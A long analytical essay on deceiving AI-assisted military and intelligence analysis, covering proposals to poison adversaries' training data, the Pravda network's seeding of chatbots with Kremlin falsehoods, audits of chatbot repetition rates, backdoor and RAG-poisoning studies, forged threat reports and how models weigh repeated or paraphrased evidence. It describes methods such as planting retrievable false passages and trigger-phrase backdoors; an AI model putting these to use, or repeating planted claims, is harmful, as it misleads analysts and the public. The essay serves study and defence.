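*Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* is a Modern War Institute essay by Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two serving U.S. Army officers writing in a personal capacity. They argue that commanders can no longer count on hiding their forces and should instead influence how the enemy interprets what he sees, fooling both the enemy commander and the AI that informs him. One of their examples is the battle of Cannae in 216 BC, where the Romans could see almost all of Hannibal's army. The centre of his line really was weak, but he had made it weak to draw them in.

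In their view, the modern equivalent is to give the enemy accurate but misleading data. A language model that checks reports one fact at a time could have trouble detecting this, because every fact would be correct.

Askew and Salinas also suggest overwhelming the enemy's AI with false signals and unfamiliar situations until enemy commanders stop trusting it. Using this against the same system as the first method may be self-defeating, since a commander who ignores his software will also ignore the false story it passes on. Choosing between the two methods resembles choosing between deception meant to mislead and deception meant to confuse. Askew and Salinas don't say how to choose, and their evidence comes from two battles fought without AI.

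*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025) argues that the United States should secretly poison the data behind the military AI of opponents such as China and Russia, starting in peacetime. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later makes mistakes. Major Aaron Conti, a U.S. Army lawyer, wrote the article in a personal capacity. He thinks an insider, such as an engineer on the opponent's own project, would have the best chance of success but would also be the hardest and riskiest to use.

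Conti argues that data poisoning fits the definition of covert action in Title 50 of the U.S. Code: secret activity to influence conditions abroad without acknowledging the American role. The president must approve such action in a formal finding, and Congress must receive notice. Conti would also apply principles from the law of armed conflict as a matter of policy, even where they are not legally binding in peacetime. Planners would target only military systems, weigh the possible harm to civilians and require a concrete military advantage.

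Conti says that poisoned data may make mistakes more likely, but he rejects the claim that it will "ensure misidentification." He expects opponents to attack American systems in the same way, and he considers these systems especially exposed because they use open, commercial and foreign data. Krohley (2025) likewise warns in *Anchoring Intelligence* that American military AI is "only as good as" its inputs.

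International law may allow some of this. The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen conclude in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that poisoning the data behind China's AI development would probably not count as a use of force. It could still break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs if the United States meant to coerce China, for instance by dictating its actions. They say they are not advocating such operations.

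These proposals are mostly about training data, and Conti's examples mainly involve recognising vehicles and terrain. Planting false news for a Chinese system to collect might also break the U.S. Army's rule against misleading the American public, because Americans and the chatbots they use can read the same web pages.

### Civilian data and the risk of escalation

In November 2026 Bresnick and Probasco warned that corrupting data as a military strategy could also profoundly affect how civilians use data. They note that even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. If armies and civilians use the same models, an attack on the data behind those models will affect civilians too.

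Samuel White, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, explains in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) how poisoning military data could harm civilians. Contaminating the petrol in an armoured vehicle does them little harm, but military and civilian systems share and reuse data, so a corrupted dataset may end up in medical systems or humanitarian aid logistics. The corrupted data can be very hard to remove once a model has learned from it. INSS, an Israeli research institute, cites a case involving warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, in which small changes to the data misdirected a clinical model. White also sees a gap in the law, because the law of armed conflict applies once fighting starts and most data poisoning would happen before then.

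The other danger is that a deceived system will help start or widen a war. Probasco and colleagues worry about honest signals as well as false ones. They write that if China comes to rely on AI to interpret world events, the United States may need new ways to send credible military and diplomatic messages. War on the Rocks describes a war game by the research organisation RAND in which machines misread such messages. When a human player withdrew forces to calm the situation, the machines tended to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to exploit. They tended to treat forces moved forward to show resolve as an imminent threat, and attack. The game predates today's language models, so it shows what kind of mistake to look for, but not how often current systems would make it.

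Deception could make such mistakes more likely. In a peacetime crisis, a false story about a coming attack might lead the other side to strike first, a risk that Fortitude did not carry because the two sides were already at war. If states planted false news widely, governments could also learn to disregard open sources, including a true report that forces were standing down.

Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in deception against Chinese surveillance. They also recommend that it talk to China about using decision-support systems responsibly, to reduce the risk of miscalculation. These recommendations are compatible if the deception is about where ships are, but would be much harder to reconcile if it were about whether the ships were going to attack.

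### Evidence from operations and from Ukraine

Doctrine and tenders show what armed forces want to do. The Zhurihe drill shows at most that one Chinese unit could fool another, and Conti's operations are proposals. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a study of military AI risk, lists data poisoning among the failures that researchers have seen in experiments with advanced models, and says these failures could plausibly affect military operations. None of this establishes that planted text has ever changed a military decision through an AI system. The lack of proof is also weak evidence that this has never happened, because a successful deceiver would keep quiet and the victim might never find out. There is better public evidence from civilian systems, such as the chatbots that have repeated false news from the Pravda network.

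Satellites, drones and mobile phones now record so much of the battlefield that a false story has to match far more observations than it did in 1944, and some people doubt that large-scale deception can survive this surveillance. A 2025 article in Small Wars Journal accepts that surprise is harder but argues that commanders can still exploit what the enemy expects. In 2019 Geist and Blumenthal went further in War on the Rocks, saying that the technologies of misdirection appeared to be winning. They recalled that an American admiral had predicted around 2000 that commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone".

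Singer (2025), in *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*, cites Operation Spiderweb from the war in Ukraine, in which Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and used them to blow up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. Ryan (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, a report for the think tank New America, argues that a "deception gap" has very likely opened between authoritarian and democratic armed forces. Spiderweb doesn't fit that claim well, since Ukraine, a democracy, deceived Russia.

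Spiderweb shows that a country can still achieve surprise in a closely watched war. But it depended heavily on denial, because the Russians had to overlook the drones, not believe a false report. It was also small, and a large deception like the imaginary army group in Kent would be much harder today, when anyone can buy satellite pictures of the empty camps. Surveillance gives less protection against false text about things that cameras cannot see. An analyst can check a report that forty ships have left port against a photograph of the harbour, but he cannot use a photograph to tell whether a leaked memo about a minister's plans is genuine.

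## The Pravda network: false news pages that reach chatbots

The Pravda network, named after the Russian word for "truth", is a large group of pro-Russian websites that pose as ordinary news outlets. Since early 2025, several groups of researchers have tested how often chatbots repeat claims spread by these sites and other Kremlin outlets. They found rates from 5 to 71 percent of answers, and much of that difference comes from the questions they asked.

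### Millions of articles and few readers

The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. It had over 190 websites at the time, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filter Russian propaganda out of its training data. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that the network launched new domains for almost every EU country around the 2024 European elections. By early 2025 it had 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions.

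Counts of the sites differ, probably because some researchers count each subdomain separately. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found 150 sites in early 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It now lists 370, of which 286 were active in April 2026. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, puts the number at roughly 90 in *Link by link* (2025). NewsGuard counted 6.3 million articles from the network in 2025. The sites write little or none of this themselves. They copy Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and Telegram channels, and rely heavily on machine translation.

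Hardly anyone seems to read the Pravda network's pages. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found that some of the network's social media accounts had an average of 23 followers. Its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) describes the sites as largely identical, automated pages. The group infers that their purpose is to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content, which it calls "LLM grooming".

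The inference is reasonable, but nobody has published an order or a plan from the people who run the sites. The closest thing to a confession comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI" (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, NewsGuard). His remark shows that the idea was circulating among propagandists, but not that the network's operators had it in mind when they built the sites. An operator whose funders judged it by the number of articles it published might have built much the same thing.

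People also help spread the pages. ISD found hundreds of webpages that link to Pravda articles, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that do the same. Such links can raise a site's rank in search results, even when the linking page warns readers about the site.

### The audits of 2025

NewsGuard published the first widely cited test in March 2025. It asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. NewsGuard's audits phrase each claim in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally whether the claim is true, a "leading" prompt assumes it is and asks for details, and a "malign" prompt asks the chatbot to write something that spreads it. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5 percent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 percent and gave no clear answer in 18.2 percent, according to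 The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own test and found far lower rates, which they reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They wrote 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and five matched very specific claims in Pravda stories. They put each prompt to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, then scored all 416 answers by hand.

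Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim, and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the link to support the claim. Of the other 30, only one identified the Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Nearly all the links came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the answers, so close to a third of Copilot's answers may have contained one. The average across the four chatbots is therefore of little use to an office that has bought only one of them.

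Alyukov and colleagues also say that NewsGuard published its audit without a full list of prompts or a scoring scheme, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. But the published breakdown counts debunked claims separately, so the last complaint must be about how NewsGuard classified individual answers. Nobody outside the company can settle it without seeing those answers.

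In a third test, reported in *Talking points* for ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 300 queries in five languages to ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. The test measured only whether an answer cited Russian state media or sites linked to Russian intelligence or disinformation, and 18 percent of answers did. The Insider reports that the share was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for manipulative ones. The share varied more by topic, from 10 percent or less for questions about war crimes or refugees to 28.5 percent for questions about Ukrainian conscription and views of NATO.

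### The audits of 2026

NewsGuard tested two chatbots separately in April 2026, one of them Mistral's Le Chat. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) used ten false claims about the war in Iran that Russian, Iranian or Chinese state-aligned outlets had spread. Le Chat repeated them in 15 of 30 English answers. It did so in one of ten answers to innocent prompts, six of ten to leading prompts and eight of ten to malign prompts.

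Anthropic's Claude, until then the best performer in these audits, repeated pro-Kremlin claims in response to three of 20 innocent and leading prompts. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, treat this as a sign that Claude had become more vulnerable in recent months. With 20 prompts, each answer moves the rate by five percentage points, so the trend is uncertain. In one answer, Claude confirmed a false claim that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying in the river Tisza while fleeing conscription. A Russian operation had invented the figure, and 11 Pravda sites had repeated it. Claude cited one of those sites and an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, but the RT article gave a total of 45 deaths, which was accurate when it appeared. An analyst who saw both citations would have thought the claim had two sources, but opening the RT article would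 have shown that it had one at most.

In July the British think tank Demos reported on some 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin founded this propaganda body, and the EU has sanctioned it. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31 percent used the foundation's narratives without mentioning their source, and 52 percent rebutted the claims.

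The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report for the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI looked for data voids, topics with few or no reliable pages, and wrote questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites were promoting on those topics. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70 percent of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71 percent. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, or roughly 20 percent of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48 percent of the answers that repeated it, or roughly 34 percent of all its answers.

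The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), found much lower rates. Greene and Shapiro built software to write questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, then put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 percent of the answers to propaganda-based questions aligned with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower still for questions based on ordinary news. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it.

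| Audit | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false Pravda stories | Repeats the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, ten from NewsGuard or on narrow claims | Supports the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 queries, neutral to manipulative | Cites a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
| Blachez, April 2026 | Ten false claims about the Iran war, in three phrasings | Repeats the claim | 50% |
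| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Ten pro-Kremlin claims, innocent and leading phrasings | Repeats the claim | 15% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims in known data voids | Repeats the claim, with or without a warning | 70–71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Aligns with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

### How the questions produce the rate

Le Chat's overall rate depends heavily on the mix of questions. It was 10 percent for neutral questions, 60 percent for leading questions and 80 percent for requests for propaganda, and NewsGuard weighted the three equally to get an average of 50 percent. If instead nine users in ten asked neutrally, one in ten asked a leading question and nobody asked for propaganda, the same chatbot's expected rate would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60, or 15 percent. NewsGuard's figure describes a stress test, and 15 percent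 is closer to what ordinary users would see, though nobody outside the companies knows the real mix.

The subject of the question has a similar effect. In the Harvard study, all 34 links to Pravda sites came from NewsGuard's prompts or the ones on very specific claims, and none came from the three prompts on widely debunked claims. GDI used only questions on which it had already found no mainstream coverage. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) drew theirs from a broad sample, and they criticise earlier work for relying on a few questions that outsiders could not inspect. Both can be right about what they measured, since the rate can be low over thousands of questions and still be high on the few that no reputable source has covered.

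Intelligence analysts ask many questions of that second kind. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. GDI put the question to Mistral eight times, and the answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact. In the answer GDI prints, Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation, which is roughly what a competent junior analyst would write. Claude's answer and a Mistral answer that states the capture as fact both count as repeating the claim, because both mention the capture, but they would leave a reader with very different beliefs.

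Analysts may also ask leading questions without noticing, because when they ask who did something, they assume that it happened. NewsGuard asked Le Chat which Iranian force had struck an Israeli military communications centre on 9 March. The chatbot gave two possible answers, Iran's Revolutionary Guards and Hezbollah. In fact, Hezbollah had hit a civilian satellite facility owned by a Luxembourg company.

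None of these audits includes human analysts, and an ordinary search engine might have shown analysts the same Pravda page without a caveat.

### Deliberate seeding or data voids

NewsGuard, the American Sunlight Project and DFRLab see a deliberate attempt to seed chatbots with falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids are a better explanation. They argue that a chatbot with a search tool uses whatever it finds, and on some topics it finds only bad pages.

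Their main argument is that if the network had successfully groomed the models, links to its sites should turn up in answers to all sorts of questions, but they turned up only for narrow ones. They accept that a campaign could target data voids on purpose, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

The prediction is weaker than it looks because a deceiver who publishes about everything will have most effect where nobody else has published, even if he never aimed at those topics. He can also create a data void by making something up. Newspapers don't report that a village has not been captured, so a false report of its capture will be the only report on the subject until someone denies it. GDI similarly calls data voids blind spots that adversaries can create as well as exploit. Lawfare, a legal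 and security publication, treats some chatbot failures as accidental results of widely repeated falsehoods and others as deliberate corruption.

Riddle, a site that covers Russian politics, concludes that the Harvard results don't contradict NewsGuard's broader trend. It expects disinformation to do well on obscure topics until they attract attention and systematic rebuttal. An analyst working on a crisis needs answers in the first few hours, when reliable information is scarcest, and the decision may be made before fact-checkers have responded.

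The two explanations suggest different remedies. A chatbot's developer can block a known set of hostile sites, but if the problem is a lack of good pages, blocking will leave the chatbot with even less to read, and someone has to produce reliable reporting. GDI tested blocking on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it they appeared in one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). GDI says the sample is too small to show a difference. Still, none of the other audits comes as close to comparing answers to the same question with and without the planted pages, and the result suggests that the claims were also reaching Claude by other routes, perhaps from sites that had repeated them.

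Checking citations would have missed some of this. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations, so GDI's testers had to work out its sources from the text of its answers.

### Pages fetched by search and pages absorbed in training

Nearly all of these results concern retrieval from the live web. In NewsGuard's general audits of false news claims, the average failure rate rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site. Sadeghi of NewsGuard explained that chatbots used to decline some questions or say that their data was out of date, but now answer from live search results. Some of the rise therefore comes from chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined.

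Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes an Estonian Language Institute benchmark that tests how models answer questions about Russian strategic narratives in English, Estonian and Russian, without web search or other tools. The article reports that versions of Claude took six of the top ten places. Claude with search did far worse on GDI's questions, but the two tests used different versions of Claude and different questions, so the contrast is only weak evidence that the fetched pages caused the worse results.

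Training is harder to study because developers rarely disclose what data they use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of the archive contains roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles were in a single release, they would make up about one item in 50,000.

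A page can be in Common Crawl's archive without ending up in a model. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue word for word. The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It also reproduced a press release from Chinese state television. It could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The test could not cover Pravda, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

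DFRLab nevertheless writes that training data "has already been compromised". That is fair for RT, but for Pravda the evidence shows only that the articles are available to developers who don't filter them out. Some developers do filter them, including those of TildeOpen, who exclude the network's domains. Even a model that can complete an RT story from its first sentence may still answer that the story is false when someone asks whether it is true.

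Better evidence that propaganda in training data changes answers comes from a study that Hannah Waight and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. An accompanying page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, describes how they gave the model Llama-2-13b extra training on state media and, for comparison, on general web text, then counted how often the retrained model gave a more favourable answer than the original. A post by solomonmg, a co-author, says they found that state-controlled media in the training data influences how models talk about politics. This is a shift in tone across many answers, while a deceiver who wants an analyst to misjudge where a brigade is needs a much more specific effect.

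### The 250-document study

Articles on this subject often cite an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of several sizes from scratch and mixed poisoned documents into the training data. About 250 documents were enough to poison a model at every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. People had expected an attacker to need a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

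The documents taught the models only to produce gibberish when a particular trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Without the phrase, they behaved normally. DFRLab says the study shows that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models. That is true only in this limited sense, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with the 405 billion of the model that DFRLab itself tested.

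Teaching a model a false belief is much harder than teaching it to respond to a trigger phrase. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other document contradicts what the model learns about it. A false claim about the war in Ukraine has to compete with everything else about the war in the training data, and the model has to repeat it in answer to questions that the deceiver did not write. A claim about an invented person or an obscure village would face less competition, and perhaps a few hundred documents would be enough, but the experiment didn't test this.

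In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) regard a general political slant as the least worrying result of poisoning because standard tests can find it fairly easily. They worry more about hidden triggers. A single false fact would fall between the two, since it has no trigger to discover and is too narrow for a bias test to detect.

### What this means for defence analysts

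*The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, a July 2026 opinion article by Mark Ginsberg in Breaking Defense, makes the strongest version of the claim. Ginsberg writes that adversaries are already poisoning the models that defence analysts and intelligence platforms rely on. But he makes the large concession that it is unclear whether the Defense Department has encountered the problem in its own systems.

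Ginsberg's evidence is the DFRLab audit and the 250-document study, and he overstates both. He lists Pravda, Glassbridge (a Chinese influence operation) and RT, then says that a major model reproduced "this content" nearly verbatim, although DFRLab could not test Pravda for this and found no memorised articles from Glassbridge's own pages. He also credits the UK AI Security Institute with evidence of adversarial content in the data behind widely used models, but in the institute's experiment the researchers added the poisoned documents to the training data themselves. His proposal that defence users should know what data their models were trained on is still sensible, because outsiders can't currently rule out the danger.

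The risk is better established for analysts who use a chatbot with web search on unclassified systems. They are exposed to the same pages as everyone else, and they more often ask the kinds of questions that chatbots answer badly.

Very little is public about classified networks, though France has disclosed some details. Its armed forces ministry signed an agreement with Mistral in January 2026 and told NewsGuard that its staff would use a customised version of Le Chat with no internet access, as Blachez reports. That closes the route by which Pravda pages reached the public version. It doesn't remove anything the underlying model absorbed in training, or protect against false pages that staff copy in from the web or forged documents already in a closed collection. No comparable account exists for American classified networks, and nobody has published an audit of a model running on one.

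## Forged reports in an analyst's document collection

An opponent can get false documents even into a closed archive, because the agency's own collectors file them. Most public research on such forgeries uses trivia questions and invented facts. The main exception is a study that used false reports about hackers and also tested whether professionals could spot the fakes.

### False reports about hackers

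Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, forged reports of the kind security teams use to follow hacking groups and the software flaws they exploit. Much of this material comes from public sources, where anyone can post. The researchers further trained GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. They then gave it the opening of a genuine report and let it write the rest. One forgery began with the true statement that the group APT41 carries out espionage for a state, then placed the group in Moscow instead of China.

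Ten professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 56 samples, half of them forged. They called forged samples genuine in 220 of 280 judgements (79 percent) and genuine samples genuine in 206 of 280 (74 percent). A verdict of "genuine" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.94, so it was almost useless as evidence that a sample was genuine. The forgeries they caught tended to contain more language errors, which current models rarely make.

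The raters could not look anything up, which made the task harder than real work. Still, the result suggests that experienced people are poor at telling whether a report is forged just by reading it, which matters for any comparison between analysts with and without a model.

Ranade and colleagues also fed a forged text to software that builds a knowledge graph, a database of named things and the links between them. The text was about the SolarWinds hack, a large espionage campaign discovered in 2020, and included a garbled passage about a user who "clicks an icon". The software stored this as one of the hackers' methods. When the researchers asked the database for the methods behind SolarWinds, it returned two from genuine reports and two from the forgery, with nothing to tell them apart. This single example gives no error rate, but it shows how a database can remove the odd wording that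 might have alerted a reader. A later paper, *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs*, focuses on provenance, the record of where each entry came from.

### How a forgery gets into the answer

Retrieval software usually turns each passage in a collection into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the question, scores each passage by how close its embedding is to the question's, and gives the language model the few passages with the highest scores. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The score measures only how closely a passage matches the subject of the question, not whether the passage is true.

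A forged report must meet two conditions, which *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out formally. It must score high enough in retrieval to be among the passages the model receives, and it must then lead the model to the false answer. These conditions can conflict, because a passage that merely repeated the question would rank very high but assert nothing.

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the planted false answer to 97 percent of the questions. The simulated attacker could not read the collection or query the model but knew each question in advance. The planted texts stated falsehoods and contained no prompt injection.

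The experiments used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the rate is out of date. The collection's size would still give little protection, because the model reads only the few texts that rank highest. In the experiments, the five planted texts made up about one in 536,000 of the collection. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved, and proposes a successor that needs just one planted text.

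### What defences achieve

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences. Combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk. *ShieldRAG* (2026) presents a newer defence that its developers call competitive even when an attacker mixes several methods.

Such comparisons usually count how often the system gives the attacker's answer. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) show that this count can be misleading. They took 100 questions from each of two standard sets and recorded four answers to each question, with and without planted passages and with and without a defence. One defence, TrustRAG, filters the retrieved passages and tries to resolve conflicts among them. On the first set, TrustRAG seemed useless when one passage was false, because the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses with or without it.

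With the TrustRAG defence, many responses mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it. A second model judged that 35 responses endorsed the false answer without TrustRAG and 11 did with it. An agency that tested its software by searching the answers for a false name could therefore reject a defence that works.

Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made matters worse, raising endorsements from 35 to 61 on the first set of questions and from 42 to 55 on the second. The model may have taken the planted passage for the reliable one because it was clear and direct, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. An agency should test such a warning on the model it uses before adding it.

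Another kind of defence looks for unusual retrieval scores and refuses to answer if it finds them. It stopped 59 of 60 answers that contained the falsehood when one of the five retrieved passages was planted, but none when all five were. The Germans had a similar problem with Fortitude, where almost every report they could compare came from the same deceiver.

Dahal and Xiong used Llama 3 and Mistral models from 2024, which are far weaker than today's best. Their results show faults in the defences and in how researchers score them, but an agency can't use those results to estimate how often a planted passage would fool the model it buys now. Experiments that skip the search step and give the model conflicting reports directly provide better evidence on current models.

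### Which of two conflicting reports wins

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), models answered disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, from two real web passages that disagreed. The researchers then edited the passages to see which changes made the models adopt a passage's answer more often. Making a passage more obviously about the question helped a great deal. Adding scientific references or a neutral tone, which people take as signs of reliability, made no difference or slightly reduced how often the models adopted its answer.

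Relevance therefore helped a forgery both in the search and in the answer. This finding comes from models of 2023, and even then GPT-4 was a partial exception, since the passages it preferred were not reliably the ones closest to the question. Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing a passage was, and the ratings had little to do with which passages the models followed in their answers.

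In later experiments, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting claims about invented people and places, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally favored claims from government agencies over those from newspapers, and claims from newspapers over those from private individuals and social media accounts. This ranking is a sensible default, but it would help a deceiver who can forge a ministry's letterhead.

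Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, studied a problem closer to an analyst's. In their scenarios, two observers contradict each other, and the model is told how often each has been right before. They asked the model which observer had the better record and, in a separate request, which account it supported. They then swapped the two records to see whether its choice of account changed. They also measured how much that choice depended on whether the supporting reports were independent.

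| Model | Identifies the observer with the better record | Change in choice when the records are swapped | Change in choice when the evidence is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |

All four models could identify which observer had been right more often, but only GPT-6 Sol always based its choice on that. Whether the evidence was independent had almost no effect on its choices, perhaps because the observers' records had already determined its answer. GPT-5.4 showed nearly the reverse pattern. An agency can't learn how a model weighs these factors by asking it whether it understands source reliability, and upgrading to a new model could unintentionally change which reports its analysts see as stronger.

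Trusting the source with the better track record is usually right, but it would have led a model that behaved like GPT-6 Sol to favor the reports of the double agent Garbo over those of a less proven source who told the truth.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt an outside error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already found plausible. This resembles Magruder's principle, and it means that a test with random false answers will probably underestimate what a well-informed deceiver could do. The paper also finds that models weigh a message differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing confirms that source.

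### Copies and paraphrases

Repetition can overturn a model's preference for official sources. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models one claim from a government agency and a contrary claim that appeared twice, both times from the same social media account. All 13 favoured the repeated claim. When the contrary claim appeared once but was attributed to two accounts, the models generally favoured the agency's claim, so the number of times the text appeared mattered more than the number of accounts named as its source. Telling the models in the prompt not to count repetition reduced the effect but usually did not remove it.

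Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined both copies and paraphrases. Of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019, they found that at least 19 percent were near-copies of another outlet's article, so any large collection of news will contain a good deal of circular reporting. They then asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had no prior information about them. In some versions of the test, they told the models that all the reports came from one story.

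| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, common origin stated | Three rewordings | Three rewordings, common origin stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

*Share of false claims accepted as true, from Metales and colleagues.*

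The two small models treated copies of a report as confirmation, and telling them not to made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so repetition could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, was not significantly more likely to accept a claim after three copies than after one report, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. A deceiver would therefore have gained more from this model by paraphrasing a forged report than by copying it.

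Gemini 2.5 Pro also reacted too strongly to the statement of common origin. Three copies of one story are still one report, and the model had accepted 64 percent of claims backed by a single report. When told that the copies shared an origin, it accepted none, and it rejected true claims in the same way. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the statement as a warning and did not count sources at all. If a model behaves this way, an opponent might be able to discredit a true report by having it copied widely.

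Newer models do much better when they know exactly who copied whom. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models a problem with a correct numerical answer. Two sources each send three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report alone is right 65 percent of the time. The prompt also states how far one source's reports tend to be right or wrong together. The more they do, the less the extra reports are worth:

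| Correlation between one source's reports | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 (always right or wrong together) | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave nearly exact answers without help and put almost no extra weight on copies or paraphrases that the prompt identified. The researchers then told them to count each source only once, a common remedy for circular reporting. Both models followed the rule perfectly, but when the reports had separate errors, it discarded good evidence and moved their answers from almost correct to typically about 21 percentage points off. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, the rule also hurt accuracy when the reports had separate errors, but it helped when they were always right or wrong together.

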